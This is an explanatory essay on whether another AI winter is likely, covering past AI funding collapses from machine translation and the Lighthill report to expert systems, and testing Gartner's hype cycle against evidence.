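# Is Another AI Winter Likely?

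## What is an AI winter, and what would count as another one?

An AI winter is a period of years when funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply and stay low. It follows an AI boom, when funding and expectations rise fast. Most histories count two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began around 1987, and both came after researchers and companies had promised more than they could build. The present boom began around 2012, when neural networks beat every rival method in an image-recognition contest. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

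Spending on AI has grown enormously since the last boom. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) puts it at around $1 billion in 1985. In 2025 investors and corporations put $581.69 billion into AI companies, more than double the 2024 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field. The two figures use different definitions and aren't adjusted for inflation, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

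Senator, who compares the 1980s boom with the current one, also describes what people experience during a winter. Research money dries up, companies stop investing and shut their pilot projects, and grant applicants write "decision support" or "machine intelligence" instead of "AI". This renaming makes winters hard to measure, because some of the work continues under other names.

### The 1984 panel

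The phrase "AI winter" was already in circulation in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and startups were multiplying. One session at the meeting was nevertheless titled "The Dark Ages of AI", and AI Magazine printed the transcript a year later (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The transcript is useful because later accounts have muddled who said what.

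Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case set five years ahead, in which the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large Pentagon program, collapses because its self-driving vehicles do not work. Japan's government abandons its Fifth Generation computer project. Every startup fails, and big companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers rush to rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from a nuclear war would chill the planet. He did not claim to have invented the name, and he thought both the worst case and a milder version were unlikely.

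Nobody in the transcript describes the chain reaction that a popular retelling attributes to the panel, in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends. Later writers trace this retelling to Crevier's history *AI* (1993). Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closest, but he called newspapers and magazines "completely and utterly irrelevant" and expected the trouble to start in big business. He said large companies had set up AI groups and filled them with people who had barely trained in the subject. Those groups would disappoint, the companies' presidents would complain to officials around the Secretary of Defense, well above the agency that paid for AI research, and the money would stop.

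Schank also feared that the "dark ages" could come in the middle of a boom, because startups and contract work were drawing people away from unsolved scientific problems. An official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had told him that the agency had more money than researchers to spend it on.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University attacked the premise, although some accounts wrongly list him as a doomsayer. He considered four things customers might misjudge: which tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. He argued that in each case, disappointed customers would learn about the technology and keep paying. An audience member objected that much of the big money was coming from companies that expected a great deal from barely trained staff. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a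 shakeout among suppliers but expected government funding to remain intact. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University offered the mildest forecast, an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile.

The optimists predicted poorly. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that by the end of the 1980s events were closely following Drew McDermott's worst case. But Schank and John McDermott disagreed about whether disappointment spreads to funders and makes them withdraw, a question that applies beyond the 1980s. A boom can disappoint many users without losing its funders.

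### Downturns that people confuse with a winter

Writers use "AI winter" for several events that can happen separately. *What happens if we have another AI winter?*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, groups limits on electricity and chips, slower progress, and a crash in AI stocks under the term. Each has its own causes and would show up in different data.

A market correction is a fall in share prices, like the sell-off of autumn 2026. It does not immediately cut laboratories' budgets, and the damage to AI work depends on whether companies then find it harder to raise money or decide to spend less. The usual comparison is the dot-com crash. Internet shares collapsed after 2000, but internet use kept growing every year.

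The collapse of one approach is a separate case. An approach here means a technique or application that attracts money as a category, such as expert systems in the past or large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) now. If buyers lose faith in one approach, backers can move to another, and AI as a whole may barely shrink. The effect depends on how much of the field relies on that approach. Senator counted two papers with LLMs in their titles at the association's main conference in 2023, 72 in 2024, and 264 in 2025. Investment has concentrated less completely. Generative AI, which includes LLMs and image generators, took $170.87 billion of the $344.66 billion in private investment that Stanford HAI recorded for 2025. Without that money, and with everything else constant, private investment would have been 49.6% lower, but the remaining $173.79 billion would still exceed the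 total for any year before 2025. Other investment would not actually stay constant, but the calculation gives a sense of how much of the field the biggest approach makes up.

A fall in total investment used to be easy to tell apart from a fall in research funding, because venture funds and corporations paid for products while government agencies paid for university laboratories. Much AI research now happens inside companies. Stanford HAI reports that of the 95 AI models the research group Epoch AI judged notable in 2025, industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. A collapse in private investment would therefore cut research directly, even if governments cut no grants.

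A stall in capabilities, in which AI systems stop getting better, might well cause a winter, but either can happen without the other. Funding could continue for years after a stall while companies put existing systems to use. And the field made important progress during its last winter. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's account of those years in Communications of the ACM, describes neural networks that read handwritten digits on bank checks starting in 1996, and software that could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer by the end of the decade. Researchers did much of this work under other labels, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, while the name AI was out of favor.

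People also confuse deliberate slowdowns with AI winters. A government might limit how large a model companies may train, or a company might hold a model back until its safety tests are done. Newspapers tend to use the same word for this and for a financial bust. For example, Kleinman (2026), in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, opens at the 2023 AI safety summit under the label "Bursting bubble". But a winter starts when backers stop believing that AI will repay them. In a deliberate slowdown they may believe it as firmly as ever, and the people who impose the slowdown usually do so because they expect the technology to be powerful. Funding is postponed, and development can resume when the rule changes or the tests are passed. Regulation is not itself a winter, though a winter might give regulators time to catch up, as Built In's *What Is AI Winter?* points out.

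Regulation could also cause a winter, if it were harsh enough that investors left and stayed away. In one scenario Senator describes, companies race to deploy systems they do not understand, a disaster follows, and governments respond with sweeping rules that cut off funding for both products and research. The winter itself would still be the loss of funding and interest, whatever caused it.

### A measurable test

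Erich Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023) defines an AI winter as any fall of 50% or more in annual global investment in AI, and excludes a loss of excitement without a loss of funding. Readers objected that the dot-com crash would probably meet an equivalent test for the internet, though hardly anyone speaks of an "internet winter". Grunewald agreed that the test was permissive and said this was deliberate.

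The definition used from here on adds two conditions to the halving. It counts a new AI winter when both of these hold:

- worldwide private investment in AI plus capital expenditure on AI is at or below half its earlier peak for three calendar years in a row;
- over the same years there is a fall in research posts, conference attendance or publications.

Private investment means money that venture funds, corporations and other investors put into AI companies. Capital expenditure means company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. The test includes both because private investment figures would miss a firm that builds data centers out of its own profits. If a startup raises money and pays it to a cloud company that spends it on chips, the same dollar counts twice. This overlap inflates the total but distorts the percentage fall much less, as long as it stays roughly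 stable. A larger problem is that Stanford HAI's private investment series leaves out Chinese state funds, which put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, by one estimate that Stanford HAI cites.

The test excludes mergers and acquisitions because they mostly transfer ownership. It covers the whole world because AI can slump in some places while growing in others. In South Korea, for example, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM.

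The research condition separates a financial bust from a contraction of the field, but its indicators are rough. Conference attendance is the easiest to find and perhaps the easiest to misread. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* warns that virtual and hybrid formats have distorted recent counts, and attributes a spike at one large conference in 2021 to its having met online. A drop the year after such a spike is weak evidence that the field is contracting. Publications were still growing in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Research posts are probably the best indicator of the three, provided one looks at junior posts. After the 1980s boom, according to Communications of the ACM, AI courses and established professors remained, and the shortage of grants mainly affected graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Conference attendance peaked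 in 1986 and did not reach its low until about 1999, so research can keep shrinking long after a financial bust.

Whether the recent drop in AI investment counts as a winter depends heavily on the definition. Total corporate investment, which in Stanford HAI's figures includes mergers, minority stakes and public offerings, fell from $360.73 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for more than half of the drop. Private investment alone fell from $145.4 billion to $104.34 billion over the same period, then set a new record in 2024.

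| Test | What it measures | Result for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Down a quarter or more for three years running | Total corporate investment | Winter in 2022–2024 (down 30%, 44% and 30% from the peak) |
| Down a quarter or more for three years running | Private investment | No winter (down 22% and 28%, then a record) |
| Down half or more in any one year | Total corporate investment | No winter, though the low point was 44% below the peak |
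| Down half or more for three years, with a fall in research | Private investment plus capital expenditure | No winter |

The loosest of these tests is too loose to be useful, because it counts as a winter the years when ChatGPT launched and reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

The halving condition has a weakness of its own, which is that it becomes easier to meet the faster a boom has been going. Private investment more than doubled in 2025. If it merely returned to its 2024 level, itself a record at the time, it would be down 56%. That is a severe shock for anyone who borrowed against further growth, yet it would leave AI companies with more new money than they had in 2021. Hence the three years and the research condition. A stricter threshold would be another way to deal with the problem: a fall of three-quarters from the 2025 figure would take private investment to about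 $86 billion, lower than in any year from 2021 on. (2025 is only the latest full year in the series, and the eventual peak may be much higher.)

A definition of an AI winter can also be too strict. Drew McDermott's worst case, taken literally, requires every startup to fail and all AI funding to vanish. Even the slump after 1987, which is widely accepted as a winter, was not that severe, since some corporate groups kept building the same kind of software under new names.

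The research condition probably also changes the number of past winters. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the 1970s were not an AI winter. A few elite laboratories lost easy military money, but membership of the main professional group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. There have been two winters judging by the budgets of the famous laboratories, but probably only one if the field must also have shrunk, which is a large difference for a forecast based on how often winters have happened.

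Waiting three years means nobody can identify a winter while it is setting in. If spending peaked in 2026 and halved in 2027, only the figures for 2029 would show whether this was a winter or a crash followed by a recovery.

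## What ended the earlier AI booms?

The earlier booms ended for different reasons. In the 1960s and 1970s, critical reviews turned American agencies against machine translation and a British research council against much of AI, and Congress stopped the US military from funding research without a military purpose. In the late 1980s, companies gave up on expert systems around the time the Pentagon moved its money to other kinds of computing, and this was the only downturn that shrank the whole field.

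### Machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that the researchers had picked in advance. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown language scholar behind the project, nevertheless forecast that machines might be translating "in important functional areas of several languages" within five years, perhaps three. Hutchins (2004) found that reporters mentioned the experiment's small scale but also repeated the forecast.

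Three US agencies paid for most of the American research that followed. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), lists $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA, about $19.8 million in all. The National Academy of Sciences had set up ALPAC in 1964 at the request of those agencies. The National Research Council was only the committee's parent body and neither paid for the research nor cut it off, though some retellings say it did both. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that the total includes conferences, the committee's own costs, work done abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment, and puts American spending on translation research itself nearer $12–13 million.

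ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing, and found that nobody had done this for general scientific writing. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force's translation unit spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine output with human correction, while outside translators charged $33. Another government service supplied better translations for $16 per 1,000 English words. There was also no shortage of human translators, as the federal employment service in Washington had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time one.

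The committee also printed samples of recent output next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the 1954 sentences were easier to read. Hutchins rightly calls this comparison flawed, because the 1954 program handled only the sentences its makers had built it for, while later programs had to handle unprepared text. That limit also explains why the demonstration had misled people, since it gave almost no information about how the method would perform on ordinary documents.

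ALPAC recommended practical aids for human translators and wanted research on language and computers to continue as science. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who chaired the committee, suggested $2.5–3 million a year for this research, more than the agencies had been spending on average. The National Academy attached his suggestion to the report because of a fear that the report, read alone, would end all support for computational linguistics.

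According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and interest in the subject became almost shameful. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. But funding had been unsteady before the report. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, and fell to $680,000 in 1965. Georgetown received nothing after 1963. Even after the report, Wayne State University kept its project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The report seems to have sped up a withdrawal that had already begun, and to have made it very hard to reverse.

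The damage was limited to one approach. Military grants funded the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously in the same years, and 1966 is not generally considered the start of an AI winter.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the cuts reached much more of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains a survey of the field by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill writes in his introduction that the chairman of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked for the survey, though popular accounts say that Parliament did. The American researcher John McCarthy, in a reply to the report, identifies the chairman as Brian Flowers.

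The council's motive for commissioning the survey is harder to establish. According to an overview attached to the survey, the council asked for an unbiased view at a time when the AI group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. The survey doesn't settle the question. Lighthill said he based it on only two months of reading and correspondence, and called the result a "highly personal view".

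Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or translating languages. Category C was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was building robots, by which Lighthill meant any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He found A and C disappointing but respectable, and thought B was failing. This threatened the whole field because B connected the other two. Without it, automation could return to engineering and brain modeling to biology, leaving research councils no separate subject called AI to fund.

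Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. If a program can choose among 10 actions at each step, it has 100,000 possible sequences to consider for a 5-step plan and 10 billion for a 10-step plan. A computer that is ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. Methods that worked on a tabletop of toy blocks therefore failed on larger problems. Programs did well only where people had built in detailed knowledge of the subject. Lighthill's best example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He considered this dependence on human knowledge a serious setback for the bolder claims about AI, but ten years later companies were selling programs that relied on it.

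McCarthy, who had helped found the field and ran its laboratory at Stanford, argued in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey's three categories left out what AI researchers mainly did or ought to do: study problem solving itself, apart from any application and any brain. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it. Lighthill had also praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI.

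Yet McCarthy conceded that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed, and that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He judged AI research "only moderately successful" so far. He and Lighthill had fairly similar views of what AI had achieved by 1973, and disagreed mostly about how long a funder should wait. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) reprints McCarthy's memory of their public debate. McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, a problem in Lighthill's own subject, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too.

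Accounts of the damage differ. Menzies writes that the government ended support for AI in nearly all British universities. According to the overview in Lighthill and colleagues, a "massive loss of confidence" lasted almost a decade, but research continued. Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex kept their AI groups. None of these accounts gives a figure for the cuts. The next big British effort was Alvey, a £350 million computing program that began in 1983 and included AI.

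### Military money with conditions

American AI in the 1960s depended on a single funder, DARPA (then called ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to Communications of the ACM. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to specific results. Then Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, barred the agency from funding work without a direct military use. Haigh dates the ban to 1973, while other histories point to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. AI's performance had little to do with the ban, but laboratories that wanted DARPA's money now had to name a military application and deliver it.

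In 1971 DARPA started Speech Understanding Research, a five-year program to build systems that could recognize speech from a limited vocabulary in close to real time. Two accounts of how it ended contradict each other. In the first, the program ran to completion, and three teams demonstrated systems in 1976. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the original goals, largely because its builders had hard-coded into it what a speaker might say.

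In the second story, which comes from Crevier's history of AI, DARPA believed that researchers had promised a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot. It got one that understood words only in particular orders, felt duped, and canceled a $3 million-a-year contract in 1974. But Carnegie Mellon could hardly have finished Harpy in 1976 if DARPA had cut off all its speech money two years earlier. A refusal to pay for a follow-up program would fit the facts better, although it would not explain the date. The stories suggest that a team can come close to its written goals and still disappoint a funder who expected more. Commercial speech recognition later used techniques developed at Carnegie Mellon, and by 2001 it was a $4 billion market.

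### Why the promises kept growing

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the crisis of the 1970s on his colleagues' forecasts. He told Crevier that researchers began by promising DARPA far too much and delivered considerably less. They felt unable to promise less in their next proposal than in the first, "so they promised more". Each renewal widened the gap between what the agency expected and what it got. Eventually some officials lost patience, and Moravec recalled talk of teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing.

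This kind of escalation is most likely when researchers have few other sources of funding and funders cannot easily judge progress. AI research certainly met the first condition. It needed large, expensive computers and had no product to sell, so, as Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, it depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. A laboratory that wrote a modest proposal risked losing funding to one that promised more.

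Moravec's account is one participant's memory, recorded long afterward, but documents from the time support parts of it. In 1972, after two decades of missed predictions, respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that a general-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. McCarthy wished that inventors of general schemes would state their hopes "in a more guarded form". But the new law would have made open-ended research harder to fund even if researchers had promised less. The law and the overpromising probably worked together. Congress forced DARPA to ask for practical applications, and the laboratories, which needed the funding, promised applications they did not know how to build.

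### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, based mainly on the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled by mid-1978, growing about 23% a year in what were supposedly the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general expansion of computing does not explain the rise. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

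However, membership is weak evidence about funding. Joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory, and according to SIGART's own bulletin, the field included many people in other disciplines who only thought that AI might be relevant to them. Membership could rise while research budgets fell, and budgets did fall at some places. Peter Hart worked on a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute until its military funding ran out, then found better-paid work in the same field. According to Communications of the ACM, he became known for his work on expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and co-founded a startup in 1983.

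British researchers had fewer alternatives, and figures from an American society are weak evidence of how they fared. The most reasonable conclusion is that Britain had its own winter, and that a few elite American laboratories had a hard decade while the field around them expanded. The 1970s do not meet the definition adopted earlier, which requires both AI spending and research to shrink worldwide. Without a worldwide series on spending in those years, it is unclear whether spending shrank, but research clearly did not.

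### Expert systems

Expert systems gave AI the paying customers it had lacked. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known advocate, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. Companies believed him and spent about a billion dollars on AI in 1985, most of it on their own AI departments. Hart remembered startups forming at about one a week.

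The standard success story was XCON. John McDermott, the optimist of the 1984 panel, designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used it to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed configurations for the factory. The first version had 480 rules. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Another common figure is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. Menzies writes only of "millions of dollars a year". DEC had good reason to advertise the higher number, and no independent audit supports either one.

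The difference matters because expert systems were expensive to keep running. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. If each of them cost the company $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the bill was about $6 million. That would be minor next to savings of $40 million a year, but it would use up nearly all of the lower estimate. (The comparison is loose, since these employees looked after other systems as well.)

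Few customers could copy even this arrangement. Companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain it. According to Communications of the ACM, most struggled to build these skills in-house, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. The programs were also brittle and could make grotesque mistakes on any case their developers had not foreseen. They could not learn from these mistakes, so every repair needed someone who understood both the business and the existing rules.

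Haigh's comparison of AI with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, is a good argument that companies in the 1980s were ready for ambitious software from universities. Both technologies started as bold ideas that many people considered impractical, led to impressive prototypes, won Turing Awards for their inventors, and reached the market through startups with close ties to universities. But relational databases became standard for corporate data, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

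The most likely reason for the difference is that an expert system contained one company's judgment about one kind of decision, while a database does the same job for a bank as for an airline. When facts change, a clerk can update a database record, and the skills needed to run a database carry over from one employer to the next. With an expert system, somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever products or procedures changed and check how the new ones interacted with the old, and experience with DEC's rules was of limited use elsewhere. Software companies could sell the same tools for building expert systems to many customers, but each customer had to pay separately to have its own rules written and maintained.

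### Lisp machines

Some of the AI industry failed because cheaper computers replaced its specialized hardware. Researchers wrote many AI programs in a language called Lisp, which ordinary computers of the early 1980s ran slowly. Two MIT spinoffs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems could run it well enough at a lower price. According to Crevier, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in one year.

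The specialized AI computers failed because better, cheaper machines replaced them, not because of disillusionment with AI. In a healthy market, the cheaper machines would have brought in more customers for AI software. But by the early 1990s Lucid, which sold Lisp for those machines, had failed too, along with most of the other Lisp companies. Weak demand for AI programs ended much of the business that had survived the change in hardware.

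### The government programs of the 1980s

Governments had joined the boom largely because they feared falling behind one another. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum warned Americans that only massive public investment in expert systems would keep Japan from overtaking them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey program, and European governments with a joint program called ESPRIT.

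The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA started in 1983 and which cost about $1 billion over ten years. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. DARPA sold the program to Congress by promising direct military uses, and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. According to Communications of the ACM, the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers became faster. Speech recognition progressed well, but most of the other AI projects disappointed, and DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987.

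Jack Schwarz, who had taken over DARPA's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally", in the words of the historian Pamela McCorduck. The size of the cut in dollars is unclear, partly because the Strategic Computing Initiative continued until 1993 while DARPA shifted its computing research toward high-performance numerical work. The program's total budget therefore does not show how much AI lost. Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure on AI funding.

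Some of the promised results arrived after the funding had moved elsewhere. In 1991 the US military used an AI planning tool from the program to organize transport for the Gulf War. Menzies repeats DARPA's claim that AI planners saved more money in that war than the government had put into AI research over decades, which deserves some suspicion because it is the agency's own. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon, whose work on autonomous vehicles DARPA had supported, steered itself for all but 52 miles of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while people worked the brake and accelerator.

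Japan kept its Fifth Generation project going for about a decade, until June 1992, but it missed its most ambitious goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 lecture, Haigh claims that Drew McDermott's worst case had fully come true by 1989. That is slightly overstated, because the Japanese and American programs both continued past that year, although neither was still a reason for optimism about AI.

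The 1984 panel had disagreed about whether disappointed customers would cause government funders to withdraw too. Roger Schank had expected company presidents to complain to the Pentagon, but none of these histories describes that happening. DARPA had its own failed projects and a new director with other priorities. Companies and the Pentagon lost confidence at about the same time because they had invested in the same methods, which had the same weaknesses for both. If funders that look independent have all invested in one approach, they can therefore withdraw at the same time without influencing one another.

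### How deep and how long

Attendance at the main American AI conference fell 74%, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to the usual figures. Menzies charts attendance at the same conference without giving exact counts, so the chart can confirm the overall trend but not these numbers. Attendance held roughly steady from 1995. The drop probably exaggerates the loss of researchers. By 1984 the conference had begun to feel like a trade show, according to Communications of the ACM, and many of the people missing in 1993 would have been vendors and customers.

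AI teaching held up much better. The ACM's 1991 model curriculum listed AI and robotics among ten subject areas that all computer science students should cover, though it allotted only nine lecture hours to them.

Historians disagree about when this winter ended. Some say 1993 and others 2000, while Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump of two decades. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Attendance had stopped falling steeply by the mid-1990s, and Menzies wrote in 2003 that AI had reached a new, sustainable level of activity. In Haigh's data from English-language books, however, mentions of artificial intelligence were still declining in 2010, at less than a third of their peak, and no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. Because many researchers had renamed their work, counts of the phrase make the slump look longer than it was.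 The winter lasted less than ten years if it ended when the decline stopped, but more than twenty if it ended only when AI regained its former standing.

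## Does hype about new technology follow a predictable cycle?

The evidence that hype follows a regular cycle is weak. Excitement about new technologies often rises and collapses, but plenty of technologies spread without a collapse, and many that collapse never recover. Still, many people in the technology industry believe roughly that every overhyped technology crashes and then recovers. They call this pattern the hype cycle, after a chart from the research firm Gartner, and some take a slump in confidence as a sign that a technology is on its way to success. If the pattern always held, another AI winter would be close to certain, and so would the recovery after it.

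### Gartner's chart

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the first chart in 1995. It shows expectations of a technology rising and falling over time in five phases:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough or demonstration gets publicity, often before there is a product to buy.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: a few early successes lead people to expect far more than the technology can do.
3. Trough of disillusionment: projects fail, interest fades and some suppliers go out of business.
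4. Slope of enlightenment: the remaining users work out what the technology is good for, and better versions appear.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream customers adopt it.

"It was really an observation we were seeing with technology," Fenn said later, in a remark reprinted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022). Fenn said that the backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple", and that mass adoption follows. Gartner's chart always ends on the plateau, with no branch for technologies that nobody gets right. According to the critic David Gerard, a writer named Fosdick had already published a similar idea in a small magazine, but Fosdick wanted to distinguish technologies that would fail from those that had a chance.

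Gartner nevertheless tells clients that the chart shows how a technology "will evolve over time". *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) reports that the firm publishes about 100 of these charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies.

### Two curves added together

*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains Gartner's hype cycle as the sum of two curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rise as excitement spreads from person to person and fall when the technology's limits become obvious. The other is an S-curve of the technology's maturity, which increases slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. If expectations collapse before the technology has matured, the sum dips, then rises to a plateau as the technology improves.

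Gartner places technologies on the chart without a formula. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, wrote down equations that produce a similar shape, with publications standing for scientific interest and patents for the technology:

- all papers published up to time t: C(t) = k / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- papers per year: N(t) = r × C(t) × (k − C(t)) / k
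- patents per year: P(t) = p × C(t − t\*)
- hype: H(t) = N(t) + P(t)

Here k is the number of papers the field will ever produce, r is how fast interest spreads, and t₀ is the moment when publishing peaks. Papers per year increase while interest is spreading and decrease as the field runs out of things to publish, so their graph is bell-shaped. The delay before applications begin is t\*, and p converts accumulated papers into patents per year. Campani and Vaglio assume that engineers draw on all the science done so far, so patents per year follow the running total of papers. Because that total never falls, patents per year rise in an S-curve and then level off.

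Papers and patents have no common unit, so Campani and Vaglio followed Gartner's practice and set the height of the peak to 1 and the plateau to 0.5. This choice partly determines whether there is a trough. With those heights, the equations produce a trough only if the delay is longer than about 60% of the width of the publication peak, measured at half its height. If the plateau is half as high, the delay has to be nearly 80% of the width. With a shorter delay, hype peaks and then sinks to the plateau without going below it.

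Campani and Vaglio found no trough when they fitted the equations to organic light-emitting diodes, a technology for flexible screens. Research took off around 1990 and patents around 1995, too close together to produce one. Publications peaked and patents leveled off, as the equations require, but the trough is the part of the hype cycle that matters for an AI winter. The model also assumes a recovery unless p is zero. Only then can it describe a failed technology, as a bell curve with no plateau after it.

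Other models are meant to explain why expectations collapse. Hashemi and colleagues imagine a shared pool of opinions about a new technology, all enthusiastic when they arrive. Experts read the oldest first. If an opinion has waited less than a fixed time, it goes back into the pool as a new enthusiastic one. After that time it turns skeptical, because people have had time to discover the technology's faults, and the expert who reads it throws it out. At first nothing leaves, so the pool grows and waiting times get longer. Eventually many opinions pass the time limit together, and the pool empties quickly. In this model, a delay in how people learn is enough to produce both a peak and a trough, even though the technology never changes.

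*Modeling Hype* describes a simulation that adds media attention and a technology that improves with use. Its preliminary runs include a recovery, but the depth and timing of the slump depend strongly on how fast the media react and how fast the technology improves. These models show that a hype cycle could happen, but predicting one would require measuring those speeds for a real technology in advance.

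### Do real technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for the energy industry from 2003 to 2009. They compared three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. Based on the results, they "strongly criticize" Gartner's approach and urge the firm to adopt a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. They found mismatches with the firm's reports and suggested that researchers could study hype without necessarily keeping the hype cycle model. Steinert co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

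Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed every Gartner emerging-technologies chart from 2000 to 2016 for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He had looked for an earlier review of how the charts had held up and found none. Some entries had vanished. The first chart, from 1995, included "emergent computing", which hardly anyone now remembers.

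The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended and quantified Mullany's work. Perhaps a fifth of technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover.

If four in ten technologies that enter a trough recover, and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies, then about half of all technologies enter a trough. Roughly three in ten fall and stay down, two in ten complete the cycle, and the other half never have a trough, either because they spread smoothly or because they disappear earlier. This assumes that The Economist used the same set of technologies for both estimates and counted every recovery as a completed cycle. The share that stays down is probably somewhat too high, since technologies that fell recently have had little time to recover.

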